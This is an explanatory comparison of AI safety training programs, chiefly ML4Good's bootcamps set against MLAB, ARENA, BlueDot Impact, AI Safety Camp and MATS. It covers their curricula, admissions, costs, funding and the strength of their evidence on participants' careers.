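# ML4Good compared with MLAB, ARENA, AI Safety Camp, BlueDot Impact and MATS

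## What ML4Good is and how its bootcamps work

ML4Good is a non-profit that runs free residential bootcamps for people who want to start a career in AI safety or move into one from another field. The bootcamps are taught full-time, and the standard ones now last eight days. The first took place in France in 2022, and ML4Good has since run or scheduled camps on four continents.

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. It includes technical research, policy and supporting roles such as operations and communications. Alignment is the part of this work aimed at making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. AI governance covers the laws, institutions and company practices that control how people build and use AI.

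Newcomers tend to reach a job in the field through a series of separate programs, known as the talent pipeline. They usually start with an introductory course, often an online one from the non-profit BlueDot Impact. They may then attend a bootcamp, and after that a research fellowship, where they spend some months doing research under a mentor, usually with a stipend. Fellowships are the hardest stage to get into. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, calls mentored research programs the most common route into a research role from outside the field, and cites acceptance rates of around 3 to 10 percent at the selective full-time ones.

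ML4Good recruits people between an introductory course and a fellowship. For its autumn camps, ML4Good (2026) sought applicants who had taken a first step, such as a BlueDot or university course, a local group's events or a lot of reading, and who wanted to move more quickly into a fellowship, a job or an ambitious project of their own.

### Origins

ML4Good's bootcamps began as one of several experiments by the AI safety unit of EffiSciences, a French non-profit founded in January 2022 to direct scientific research towards large global problems. The unit spent its first year on field-building, which means recruiting, training and connecting people so that a research field grows. It put on talks and hackathons, taught accredited courses at French universities, set up study groups and ran a bootcamp. In 2023, three members of the team, Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, judged that the bootcamp had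 been their best program. They based this on the team's own estimates of counterfactual impact, the difference between what participants did and what they would have done without the program.

The failure of the study groups helps explain why the bootcamps are residential. EffiSciences put twenty students, most of whom had already been to a camp, into four groups of five and left them to work on AI safety projects with a weekly discussion. The remote groups had trouble finding a time to meet and soon stopped trying. Some students gave up once they were on their own, and hardly anyone accepted the offer of help.

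The team created the bootcamp by condensing two existing programs into ten days. The coding came from MLAB, a longer machine-learning bootcamp run by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, and the reading came from AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory alignment course. EffiSciences then helped other groups copy the bootcamp. A group in Lausanne that grew out of the first French camp ran one in Switzerland, and organizers in Germany prepared another.

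For about two years ML4Good stayed a loose network in which whoever was keen enough organized the next camp. It became a separate organization around the start of 2025 so that it could employ full-time staff and raise longer-term money. According to *Governance Curriculum Developer and Lead Instructor*, an ML4Good job advertisement from that time, it had run eleven camps, including its first outside Europe, in Brazil in the summer of 2024. Carolina Oliveira, then one of ML4Good's two full-time employees, told the interviewer Gergő Gaspar in 2025 that the organization was running twelve camps that year alone.

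### What participants do

An early camp brought two teachers and 16 to 20 participants to a rented lodge in the countryside. Participants coded for about seven hours a day. They started with the basics of PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, and worked up to writing a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, from scratch. They then learned the basics of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, and of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network. In the evenings the teachers summarized the alignment course, gave talks on the AI safety literature or handed over to visiting machine-learning researchers. According to Dana and colleagues, reading and small projects replaced the coding towards the end of the ten days.

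The exercises in ML4Good's course repository are public. Participants attack an image classifier by tampering with its input, and use a method called Grad-CAM to see which parts of a picture drove a classification. They also look inside a transformer for induction heads, components that continue a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Another notebook covers reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses human judgments of a model's answers to train it. Several exercises have a normal and a hard version, because the camp accepts beginners in machine learning and hopes to keep advanced students busy too.

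Coding took up less of the bootcamp over time. *Reflections on ML4Good*, a participant's account of the 2024 camp in Germany, describes the content as roughly half technical. In that half, participants still built GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch, using material selected from ARENA, a longer technical bootcamp. The other half was mostly discussion groups on when advanced AI might arrive, how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, and how governments might regulate AI. By early 2025, a camp also set aside one day for a literature review and the last two days for a project. Oliveira told Gaspar that ARENA was "extremely technical" by comparison, and that ML4Good's added content was meant to help participants make informed choices about what to do next.

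### The governance track and the turn to professionals

Once half the program no longer needed code, a camp without any was a fairly small step. The first took place in Europe from July 17 to 27, 2025. ML4Good (2025) announced it as a ten-day course in governance, communication and strategy that required no technical knowledge. According to the job advertisement for its lead instructor, the programming would be replaced by workshops on explaining AI risk, planning for scenarios, responding to policy consultations, drafting standards and speaking to the media. The sources differ on how much of the old course would remain. The advertisement expected about 60 percent of the technical curriculum to stay. Oliveira, speaking shortly before the camp, when the curriculum was still unfinished, said that around 40 percent of the new one built on the old. Either the plan changed in the months between,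 or one of the figures mistakenly gives the share that was new instead of the share that was kept.

ML4Good was already changing whom it recruited, and the governance camp suited that change. Oliveira said the first camps drew mainly on students at the founder's university, though her account is partly a reconstruction because she was not there at the start. In the year or so before the interview, the organization began to look for people with work experience. She gave Gaspar two reasons. The first was that the board expected advanced AI sooner than before and wanted people who could contribute right away, "rather than having them go through multiple fellowships." The second was that experienced people are easier to place, since many of the jobs that need filling are not academic.

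In 2026 the two tracks ran side by side. The technical track is for people with some technical background who want a role that needs it. The governance and strategy track takes in policy, operations, media and field-building as well. Both last eight days, with about 20 people in a cohort and all teaching in English. Tuition, food and lodging are free, and participants pay for their own travel unless they need help with it. ML4Good's spring call and the later one for autumn gave these dates:

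| Track | Place | Dates in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Western Europe | April 11–19 |
| Technical | South Africa | April 17–25 |
| Technical | Central Europe | May 6–14 |
| Technical | Canada | June 1–9 |
| Technical | United Kingdom | September 2–10 |
| Technical | France | September 26 – October 4 |
| Governance and strategy | South Africa | April 17–25 |
| Governance and strategy | Europe | May 4–12 |
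| Governance and strategy | France | September 14–22 |
| Governance and strategy | France | October 19–27 |

The autumn call also said that a date in East Asia would probably follow.

A shorter event in September 2026 focused on professionals more than any of these. ML4Good and a company called EquiStamp ran a five-day residential seminar in East Sussex for 19 senior legal, governance and risk professionals from 12 jurisdictions. *What I learnt co-leading an AI Safety bootcamp* (Hernandez, 2026) explains that the organizers looked for people who already ran legal, compliance or risk functions and had little or no contact with AI safety circles. The sessions followed an AI system from training through evaluation to safeguards, and tied each stage to questions these people meet at work, such as what to ask a vendor and where the vendor's safety claims fail. The aim differs from the standard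 camp's because Hernandez wants lawyers and compliance officers to change practice inside the companies where they work, so a participant who goes home to the same job can count as a success.

ML4Good's bootcamps are set to become more varied. In its form for prospective teachers, ML4Good seeks people who could teach at a bootcamp for founders of new organizations, and people with expertise in biosecurity. The deadline for the first season of 2027 is November 22, 2026.

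### Getting in

Applicants first fill in a written form, which takes 30 to 45 minutes and directs them to the cohort for their region. Each camp serves one region, partly to reduce travel and partly so that participants can stay in touch. A typical round receives 130 to 150 applications. People read all of them, without AI tools, and invite around 40 applicants to an interview. About 20 get a place, which is roughly one in seven applicants and half of those interviewed.

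ML4Good added the interview recently, after applicants began using language models to write their answers. The written form had been enough for years, but AI-generated text made it harder for the organizers to tell applicants apart, especially on commitment to AI safety, which they most wanted to assess. A language model can write a convincing paragraph about that commitment whether or not the applicant has it. The interview is a call of about 15 minutes with three or four questions, mostly on motivation and plans. The form has also become stricter. In the summer 2026 version, ML4Good (2026) warns that it will reject applications with AI-written content and invites people to answer in bullet points.

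Technical background counts for less in the interview than what a candidate plans to do after the camp. Oliveira told Gaspar that if someone is really driven to work in the field, the camp can provide the context and the skills. Dana and colleagues gave an older argument for the same policy in the EffiSciences report. They saw people leave their programs keen to do research but fail to find a first internship because there were so few. Only the very motivated and very able got past that point, and the team advised other field-builders to expect most of their impact to come from a small number of such people, who they think can be recognized in advance. ML4Good's selection process, which ends with a 15-minute call, relies heavily on that last claim, but ML4Good has not shown that its interviewers can identify the people who later go into the field.

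Accepted applicants agree, without signing anything, to do 10 to 20 hours of preparation before the camp and to answer surveys after it. They join a Slack group and receive a guide to the camp. At the time of the interview, they could also claim up to €180 towards travel. After the camp there is little formal follow-up beyond occasional meetups at conferences and news by message.

### Costs and funding

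A camp cost about €30,000 on average in 2025, or about €1,500 for each of 20 participants. The largest expense is staff, made up of the teachers, two to four teaching assistants, and a chef for the vegan meals. The venue is the second largest and accounts for much of the difference between countries, since renting a house costs far more in Britain than in Brazil or Colombia. The cheapest camp Oliveira mentioned cost €22,000 for 20 people over eight days. The most expensive cost about €40,000 for 26 people, which is close to the average per person, though the organizers had planned for 30.

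Dana and colleagues put the 2023 figure lower, at about €900 per participant for a camp two days longer. Oliveira, however, thought that camps had probably cost more before ML4Good had full-time staff and settled routines. Perhaps they were not counting the same costs, as EffiSciences relied heavily on volunteers and may have paid its teachers little or nothing. The €30,000 may also leave out the pay of the two permanent employees, because when Oliveira listed what goes into it, she mentioned people hired for the camp but not them. The full cost of a place is therefore probably somewhat above €1,500.

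Most of ML4Good's known funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, though some camps also drew on Erasmus+, the European Union's education and training program. The grant page, Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* (2025), records £114,504 (about $140,000) in January 2025, after earlier support in May 2024. The site of Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies much of the grantmaker's money, lists a later grant of £709,496 (about $955,000) over two years, or about £355,000 a year. Running twelve camps a year, as in 2025, would cost €360,000 at the average price. A pound is worth more than a euro, so this grant alone could pay for a year of camps and leave a little for salaries.

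### Two participants' accounts

*Reflections on ML4Good* is an account of the 2024 German camp by a participant who was new to AI safety and wanted contacts, technical skills and an overview of the available jobs. It was one of the bigger camps. *ML4Good Germany Camp 2024*, another participant's account, lists 25 participants, including students, researchers and serial entrepreneurs, along with five teaching assistants, three organizers and a cook. The newcomer thought the technical teaching was good and kept asking for more of it on the feedback forms, though there were too many forms. After the transformer lecture, the newcomer felt sure of being able to explain the idea to a mathematics undergraduate. The most valuable part was time for "focused self-reflection in a motivating atmosphere," followed closely by friendships. The newcomer warmly recommends the camp to people in a similar position,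 but cautions that ten days will not make anyone an expert in technical AI safety, "or frankly even remotely competent."

A mid-career project manager with no background in machine learning attended the governance camp in Lyon in May 2026, mainly to find out whether the arguments about AI risk would hold up over a week with people who think about them seriously. The project manager also wanted some structure, and to learn whether AI governance was a career to commit to or just a pleasant subject to read about. The camp covered how developers train a language model, from the first pass over huge amounts of text to the later rounds that shape its behavior, and how evaluators test one, including the problem that a model may notice it is being tested. It also covered the EU's AI Act and recent state laws in California and New York. The project manager had expected a uniform call for regulation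 but found that people disagreed about how soon advanced AI would come and which measures matter. Participants spent the last day and a half on projects of their choice, and the project manager worked on fellowship applications. By the end, the project manager had not decided whether to work on governance full-time or contribute from a neighboring field.

The advice from Lyon is also more specific about who should not apply. Someone who already knows they want to do alignment research, and wants deep technical training for it, will probably find the camp too broad. The advice does encourage applications from mid-career people who fear they do not belong, and from people without a technical background who accept that they will read more than they build.

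Both accounts are by people who enjoyed the camp and wrote to encourage others, and disappointed participants have less reason to write. ML4Good itself said in an early 2025 job advertisement that participants consistently score the camp above 9 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it.

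## MLAB and ARENA, the longer technical bootcamps

Redwood Research ran the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) only twice, in January and August 2022, for three weeks each time in Berkeley, California. MLAB was one of the two programs that EffiSciences condensed into the first ML4Good camp. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the online forum LessWrong, helped to run the January camp. In *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, the two organizations said they expected about 20 people, but 28 took part. Redwood planned for about 40 in August.

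Buck Shlegeris of Redwood designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the coding school App Academy. The teachers were to be engineers from alignment organizations. Participants learned by writing small working versions of existing software. In the first week they built a renderer, which turns a description of a scene into a picture, followed by the image-recognition network ResNet and a simple copy of part of PyTorch. In the second week they wrote two early language models, BERT and GPT-2, and loaded the real BERT's trained weights into their own version. The third week covered reinforcement learning and ways to split the training of a large model across many processors. An optional fourth week was for projects.

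Redwood Research's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* describes about eight hours a day of pair programming, in which two people work on the same code, plus lectures and readings. Redwood wanted strong programmers who were comfortable with about a year of university-level applied math, and expected half of them to be students and half professionals. It paid for travel, housing and food. Participants worked at Constellation, a Berkeley office they shared with staff from several AI safety organizations.

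Participants in the January camp were surprised by how little of the main curriculum dealt with alignment. Shlegeris had left it out on purpose. He thought alignment research on machine-learning systems takes basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general, so people might as well learn the skills first and apply them later. But the same skills are just as useful for building more powerful AI, so Redwood strongly favored applicants who wanted to work on alignment or on other causes within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

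Redwood hired three of the 28 participants in the January camp and three of the teaching assistants, and a fourth participant turned down an offer. About two thirds of the participants were students who could not start a job right away, so four offers is a lot for the nine or so who could, though Redwood had already selected these people and watched them work for three weeks. Redwood now has no plans for another camp and gives out the curriculum on request.

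### From MLAB to ARENA

Callum McDougall founded ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which keeps much of MLAB's approach. *ARENA 2.0* (McDougall and O'Rourke, 2023) reports that the second camp's curriculum drew on MLAB, a deep-learning course by Jacob Hilton, and feedback on the first camp. The second camp kept MLAB's emphasis on exercises and, in a four-day chapter on training models across many processors, some of its more specialized engineering. Participants gave that chapter's structure a median rating of only 5 out of 10, and McDougall and O'Rourke decided to move the essential parts into other chapters and drop the rest. ARENA now spends a week on testing language models, a topic that was not in MLAB's published schedule.

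ML4Good asked to use some of ARENA's material in 2023. Its technical course therefore draws partly on MLAB, first directly and then through ARENA.

### The five weeks of ARENA 8.0

The eighth ARENA camp ran from May 25 to June 26, 2026, at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office that houses AI safety organizations, research fellowships and independent researchers. Each week had its own subject:

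- **Neural network fundamentals (May 25–29).** A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, and training it means changing those values little by little until its output improves. This week was optional, but only two of the 27 people who started skipped it.
- **Transformers and interpretability (June 1–5).** Participants built a transformer and then looked inside trained ones to work out which components produce a given behavior. Some got through only about half of the material. It was still the most popular week, the favorite of nine people.
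- **Reinforcement learning (June 8–12).** Participants trained programs by reward, starting with simple simulated environments and moving on to the methods developers use to shape the behavior of language models.
- **Evaluations of language models (June 15–19).** An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Participants wrote multiple-choice tests, built agents (models that act through software tools) and tested those too. New material covered AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its developers.
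- **Final projects (June 22–26).** Participants did a week of research, typically by reproducing a published result and sometimes extending it. ARENA also used this week for career talks and put participants in touch with former participants who now work in the field.

A normal teaching day had a morning lecture followed by hours of pair programming. Participants filled in a two-minute form each evening, and an algorithm used their answers to pair them with the people they worked with best. Pairs who got stuck could call a teaching assistant through Slack. Around ten of the 26 participants who finished criticized some aspect of the lectures, most often that they were rushed, while about as many praised them. Participants disagreed most about pair programming, though many considered it the best format for the material.

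### Who gets in

ARENA applicants fill in a form, take a coding test and have an interview. ARENA looks for good Python, some linear algebra, calculus and probability, and a clear idea of how the applicant could contribute to technical AI safety. For the previous camp, it described the test as "Leetcode-style," meaning short programming puzzles like those in software job interviews. Like Redwood, ARENA tries to pick people who will go into AI safety rather than AI development generally.

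ARENA 8.0 drew 571 applications, up from about 370 for the previous camp. ARENA's impact report lists 30 offers in one passage, but in another it lists 35 people selected, eight of whom could not come. The second figure is consistent with the 27 who started, and perhaps the 30 were only the first round of offers. Between one in 16 and one in 19 applicants were accepted, compared with about one in seven at ML4Good.

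One person left partway through and 26 finished. Twelve of those who finished had a doctorate or were working on one, making this the most academically senior group ARENA has had. Eight were already in AI safety work or fellowships when they arrived. ARENA says, "We are not a true entry-level AI safety programme." Participants get no stipend, but ARENA pays for their travel, housing and food.

### What participants said they learned

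ARENA surveyed the finishers just before the first day and again on the last. Both surveys asked them to rate their own skills from 1, a complete beginner, to 10, a complete expert. These are the averages:

| Skill | Before | Last day |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| PyTorch | 4.3 | 7.0 |
| Interpretability | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Evaluations of language models | 3.7 | 7.3 |
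| Building a small transformer from scratch | 6.6 | 9.2 |
| Building an agent with deep Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method | 3.3 | 7.9 |

Participants very likely learned something from five weeks of full-time teaching, and their ratings are more believable because they cover specific tasks. Someone who has just built a deep Q-learning agent has a fair idea of whether they could do it again. It is much harder to tell from the table how much they learned. There was no comparison group, and participants graded themselves at the end of an experience they had enjoyed, which may have made them generous. But after the sixth camp, some participants told ARENA that they had rated themselves too highly at the start because they did not yet know what they were missing, so the surveys understated their progress.

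ARENA's 2026 summer group was its most senior so far and came through its most competitive round, yet it rated its starting skills lower than the winter group had. In reinforcement learning, the summer average was 3.0 and the winter average was 4.0. ARENA doesn't think the summer group was weaker, and suggests that its many doctoral students from other fields were especially aware of what they had left to learn. If that is right, the ratings partly measure modesty and are a poor way to compare cohorts, which is another reason to treat them with caution.

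McDougall and O'Rourke wanted to avoid relying on self-reports by grading the final projects on depth of understanding, originality and code quality, which would be a better measure. Three years later, ARENA's assessment still relies mostly on the two surveys.

### Jobs

On the last day of ARENA 8.0, six of the 26 people who finished had full-time AI safety jobs starting within four months. All six had received their offers before the program began, so ARENA did not get them those jobs, although it may have made them better at the work.

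Another six were in a hiring process, and two of them said this was a direct result of being at ARENA and LISA. ARENA calls these two cases "counterfactual placements," which is premature because a hiring process can end in rejection. As of the last day, these two possible jobs were the only career effect that participants themselves attributed to the program. Of the remaining 14 people, eight were applying for jobs in the field, five planned to apply, and one intended to work where AI safety overlaps with biosecurity.

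That is a small number, but the last day is too early to count. Most people need months to find a job, and some of these participants still had a doctorate to finish. The figures for the two previous camps were also taken at the end. In winter 2026, four people were in hiring processes, and ARENA credited one of those to the program. In autumn 2025, four held confirmed offers, which in ARENA's wording could include offers to continue in work they already had. In 2023 McDougall and O'Rourke said they would contact participants again after about six months, which would be far more informative. ARENA names places where former participants have gone, including the MATS research fellowship and the UK's AI Security Institute, but gives no numbers.

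Participants' average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10, and 18 of the 26 said their career goals had shifted at least partly.

### How long the material would take alone

ARENA also asks participants how long they would have needed to learn each week's content to the same standard on their own. For ARENA 8.0, the average estimates add up to 9.6 weeks for the four taught subjects, which the program covers in four weeks, so participants reported a speed-up of about 2.4 times. ARENA instead compares the 9.6 weeks with the full five-week program, which suggests that the camp roughly halves the time, but the fifth week is a project week that the estimates don't cover.

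| Estimated weeks of self-study | Autumn 2025 | Winter 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Transformers and interpretability | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Evaluations of language models | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Total | 10.8 | 9.4 | 9.6 |

These estimates are participants' guesses, and ARENA did not follow similar people learning alone, so they cannot show how long that really takes. They do show that people who had just finished the course thought it had saved them time, and on which topics. In all three cohorts, the estimate for evaluations was fairly close to the single week ARENA spends on them. In summer 2026 it was the lowest of the four estimates, which fits that cohort's comments that they could have learned much of the material independently.

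They also assume that the person would have finished. One participant said the main benefit was not speed but "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen." Without ARENA, someone like that might have studied for two weeks and then stopped, in which case 9.6 weeks would understate the camp's value. Others do finish alone, including Zhang (2026), a software engineer who had encountered machine learning during a master's degree. In *My Experience Self-Studying The ARENA Program*, Zhang rated the experience 9 out of 10 but found that studying alone could get isolating.

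The estimate for interpretability has fallen by almost a third over three cohorts. This may be because some of the summer participants got through only half of the interpretability material, and so had less to imagine learning by themselves. AI tutors may also have made it easier to learn alone, and Zhang used one to start out in interpretability. But tutors may matter less, because they should also have lowered the estimate for reinforcement learning, which has not fallen. With fewer than 30 people in each cohort, some of the change could also be chance.

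ARENA's materials are public, and other groups have begun to teach from them at a slower pace. AI Safety Montréal's *AI Safety Technical Fundamentals*, a free program of 14 Saturdays for people who study or work during the week, began in November 2026. It has an instructor and up to 12 places per session, and applicants submit a sample of their code instead of taking a coding test. ARENA scheduled a ninth camp for October 5 to November 6, 2026, with about 30 places and broadly the same structure. By the end of November it had called for applicants to a tenth.

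### What the extra weeks allow

The most obvious difference from ML4Good is the amount of practice. Three weeks of MLAB included about 120 hours of pair programming, and the second ARENA camp, a six-week program, aimed for at least 240 hours of study. An eight-day ML4Good camp would have fewer than 30 hours of coding if it kept the seven-hour days of the early camps and spent half its time on code. That is enough time to build a transformer once with help close by, but not to spend a week on reinforcement learning and another on a research project. Even at ARENA, six of the 26 finishers wanted a longer program, mainly to review the material and catch up if they fell behind.

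A longer stay in a shared office also gives participants more contact with people who already work in the field. ARENA 8.0 participants rated being at LISA 9.4 out of 10, and many said they learned most about the wider field over lunches and dinners. An ML4Good camp in a rented house can invite speakers, but its participants mostly eat with each other. The longer stay requires five weeks away from a job or a degree without pay, or four for those who skip the first.

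ML4Good also has a different aim, since Oliveira saw its broader, less technical content as a way to help participants choose their next step. ARENA's early results give her view a little support. When McDougall and O'Rourke asked the 2023 participants how their career plans had changed, one of the most common answers was that they had become more interested in governance. This surprised the organizers, who had set out to train people for technical work.

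## BlueDot courses, AI Safety Camp and MATS

ML4Good, MLAB and ARENA teach people full-time for a few days or weeks. BlueDot Impact teaches online, in small discussion groups that people can fit around a job or a degree. AI Safety Camp and MATS do fairly little teaching. Their participants learn mainly by doing research, part-time from home at AI Safety Camp and full-time under a mentor at MATS.

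### BlueDot Impact

BlueDot course participants do readings and exercises on their own, then discuss them in a group with a facilitator. In 2022 BlueDot Impact struggled to find enough facilitators and sent last-minute messages to people it knew. By 2024 it had recruited Teaching Fellows, who work at least half-time and lead five to ten courses each. It also broke up groups with poor attendance so that the people who did turn up had others to talk to. BlueDot used software to check applicants against set criteria, whereas ML4Good had people read every application.

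In November 2026 BlueDot took applications for its AGI Strategy and Frontier AI Governance courses and for an "Incubator Week" in San Francisco. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) The application dates come from Larkin's list, which is meant for programs that are free to participants, pay them or cover their costs.

The best evidence on what BlueDot's participants do next comes from its 2022 alignment course, which used a curriculum designed by the researcher Richard Ngo. BlueDot received 450 applications and made 342 offers, at a cost of about £440 per student. It judged from the application forms and CVs that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. In 2024 it looked up each person's online profiles and writing, sent a survey, and concluded that 123 were now working on AI safety more or less full-time. The share had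 risen from 5 percent to 36 percent, though BlueDot gives the later figure as 37 percent.

The course did not cause all of that rise. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for getting there. Some of them would have found such work anyway, especially as there were far more openings by 2024. Some probably attended other programs in the meantime, and BlueDot, ARENA and MATS could each count someone who attended all three as a success. The 342 are people who were offered a place on the course, and BlueDot had no reliable record of attendance in 2022, so a few of the 123 may hardly have taken it.

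BlueDot turned down 108 applicants, who could have served as a rough comparison group, but its study does not cover what they did next. Even that comparison would have favored the course if BlueDot had accepted the most promising applicants.

BlueDot makes a more careful claim about the other 20, who had applied with plans for a different career or no career plans at all. It compared those plans with what they had done since, read their survey answers, and came to believe that most of them would not be in the field without the course, though its conclusion counts all 20. They had applied to a course on alignment, so they already had some interest in the subject, and some might have entered the field later anyway. Still, they are a much better starting point than the 105. If all 20 owe their careers to the course, it moved about 6 percent of those admitted, at around £7,500 per person moved.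 If "most" means only 11, the cost is nearly £14,000 each.

The figure of 20 could also be too low. BlueDot credits the course only with helping the other 85 find good roles sooner and do better in them, but people who intend to change career don't always do it. The course may have been decisive for some of the 85 as well, and there is no way to tell which ones from the study.

### AI Safety Camp

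AI Safety Camp takes place online. Its eleventh round ran from January to April 2026, with teams working on projects that the organizers had approved beforehand. The event listing *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*, from Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker, gives 27 projects and a commitment of 10 hours a week, including a weekly meeting. Over three months that comes to about 130 hours, slightly more than the pair programming in three weeks of MLAB.

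AI Safety Camp's organizers choose the projects first. Prospective project leads propose ideas and are expected to have some research experience, which can come from an earlier round of the camp or from MATS. The organizers help them turn their ideas into plans and reject projects they think would advance AI capabilities more than safety. Team members then apply and each lead picks a team, so admission depends a good deal on what the particular project needs.

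The projects vary widely. One coordinator handles technical and conceptual research, and another handles efforts to stop or pause AI development. A team in the tenth camp worked on expanding the campaign group PauseAI, and one in the eleventh planned a YouTube channel. Many leads are not established researchers, so people with little experience may be guiding people with even less. The organizers accept this because they can take far more people than if they had to compete for well-known mentors. They also think that planning a project and working on it with a team is easier than mentoring in general.

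AI Safety Camp may not pay participants. For its eleventh camp, it proposed stipends of $1,500 for a lead and $1,000 for a team member, but only for people who said the money would help. It had no funds for stipends when it began looking for leads. It later set aside some matched donations for participants on low incomes.

#### The outside assessment

The camp's organizers commissioned Arb Research, a research consultancy, to estimate how many new AI safety researchers the camp produces. Holton and Yagudin wrote the assessment. Arb's two directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had both attended the camp, so Holton did the investigation independently, though the directors and the organizers could comment before publication. The assessment still gives Leech as a typical example of a researcher the camp produced.

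Holton and Yagudin traced the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth AI Safety Camps, all held online. They found 21 who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had published something afterwards, not counting the camp project or any work that grew from it. They then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people, or 7.9 percent of the 101, who had plausibly changed direction after the camp. One was Fabien Roger, who went on to work at Redwood Research.

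They also surveyed participants from all the camps and got 24 replies, about a tenth of the total. Four people (17 percent) said the camp had been pivotal in starting them on alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. But people with strong feelings are more likely to reply. If the camp made no difference to anyone who didn't reply, the 17 percent falls to 1.6 percent.

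Holton settled on 5 to 10 percent with 70 percent confidence, which is too confident. With only eight cases among 101 people, chance alone gives a 70 percent range of roughly 5 to 11 percent, even if the camp changed the course of all eight. The estimate therefore doesn't account for the possibility that some of them would have gone into research anyway, which Holton and Yagudin list as a problem because the camp attracts people who are already interested. Counting publications also biases the estimate downward, because it misses anyone who went into policy, operations or campaigning.

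To get a cost, they divided the camp's yearly budget by the number of new researchers, assuming 100 participants a year:

| Yearly budget | If 10% become researchers | If 5% do |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 each | $12,000 each |
| $300,000 | $30,000 each | $60,000 each |

Holton and Yagudin use the middle two figures, $12,000 to $30,000, as their main estimate. But the two budgets are for different kinds of camp. In its plans for the tenth camp, AI Safety Camp budgeted $58,000 for a minimal version, with two organizers who would start the program but give the teams no continuous support. The full version, at $313,000, included a third organizer and $185,000 in stipends. A camp without continuous support may well produce fewer researchers, so the $6,000 figure is particularly doubtful. The full version was also meant for 125 team members, which would lower the figures in the second row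 to about $25,000 and $50,000.

Holton and Yagudin calculated that the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, was paying about $53,000 a year for each person it supported to learn AI safety skills. The camp looks cheap by comparison, but it works with people at an earlier stage, and many of the people it brings into the field will need such a grant later. Holton had expected nearly everyone to be heading for the field already and was surprised by how many clearly were not.

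#### The "last" camp

Even after the assessment, the camp's organizers had not found funding for another round, and on January 24, 2024 they published an appeal titled "This might be the last AI Safety Camp." GreaterWrong's index of AI Safety Camp posts also lists a follow-up from January 2025, "We don't want to post again 'This might be the last AI Safety Camp'."

AI Safety Camp went on to run its tenth and eleventh camps, though the eleventh hosted fewer than the 40 projects its organizers had hoped for. For the twelfth, it asked for $126,000 to cover basic costs and another $54,000 to plan further ahead and perhaps hire an extra organizer. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, agreed to match donations until the end of March 2026. According to Larkin, team applications opened again on November 13, 2026 and closed on November 29, so the camp is still running, but its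 organizers have to raise money from one round to the next.

### MATS

MATS, which originally stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, is a research fellowship in Berkeley and London. It began in late 2021 and had 631 alumni by the time it recruited for winter 2027. Fellows commit 40 hours a week. Most define their own project with their mentor in the first few weeks, and a research manager helps when the project stalls or the fellow needs career advice. In past rounds, fellows wrote a research plan partway through and presented a poster at the end.

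MATS used to run two cohorts a year and added an autumn one in 2026. All four cohorts below include housing and meals, and MATS also pays for travel.

| Cohort | Dates | Stipend | Budget for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | June–August | $15,000 in total | $12,000 in total |
| Autumn 2026 | September 28 – December 4 | $5,000 a month | $8,000 a month |
| Winter 2027 | January 19 – April 10 | $6,400 a month | Up to $16,000 a month for technical work, $8,000 for other work |
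| Summer 2027 | June 1 – August 20 | $19,200 in total | $24,000 in total |

The autumn cohort lasted ten weeks and the others last twelve. Fellows can then apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, which pays $7,680 a month for the winter cohort. MATS (2026) reports that about 75 percent of fellows continue, and that the extension accounts for about 60 percent of the time fellows spend in the program. MATS also has a separate residency for researchers with their own research agendas. Larkin lists it as lasting 6 to 24 months and paying $155,000 to $285,000 a year.

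#### Getting into MATS

MATS accepts about 4 to 7 percent of applicants. For winter 2027, applicants chose among seven tracks, including empirical research, theory, policy and biosecurity. The first stage took a few hours and included written answers, the names of two references and a 20-minute reasoning test. People who advanced in the empirical track then took one or two more tests. The coding test lasts 3 to 5 hours. Applicants then chose which mentors to apply to, and mentors often set their own interviews and tasks. MATS made offers by matching the mentors' rankings with the applicants'. Applications closed on September 6 and offers went out in November.

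#### What alumni do afterwards

MATS published its most detailed analysis of alumni careers in 2024. It had surveyed people from its first four programs (winter 2021–22 to summer 2023), and 72 of them, or 46 percent, replied. Of these, 78 percent were working on alignment: 49 percent had a job or internship in alignment or control, and 29 percent were doing alignment research independently, which is often less secure. One respondent had applied for AI safety jobs for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful.

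The 46 percent response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom about 56 are known to have been working on alignment. The true share was therefore between 36 percent, if none of the non-respondents were, and 90 percent, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but the true share was probably below 78 percent, because people whose careers went well have more reason to answer a survey like this.

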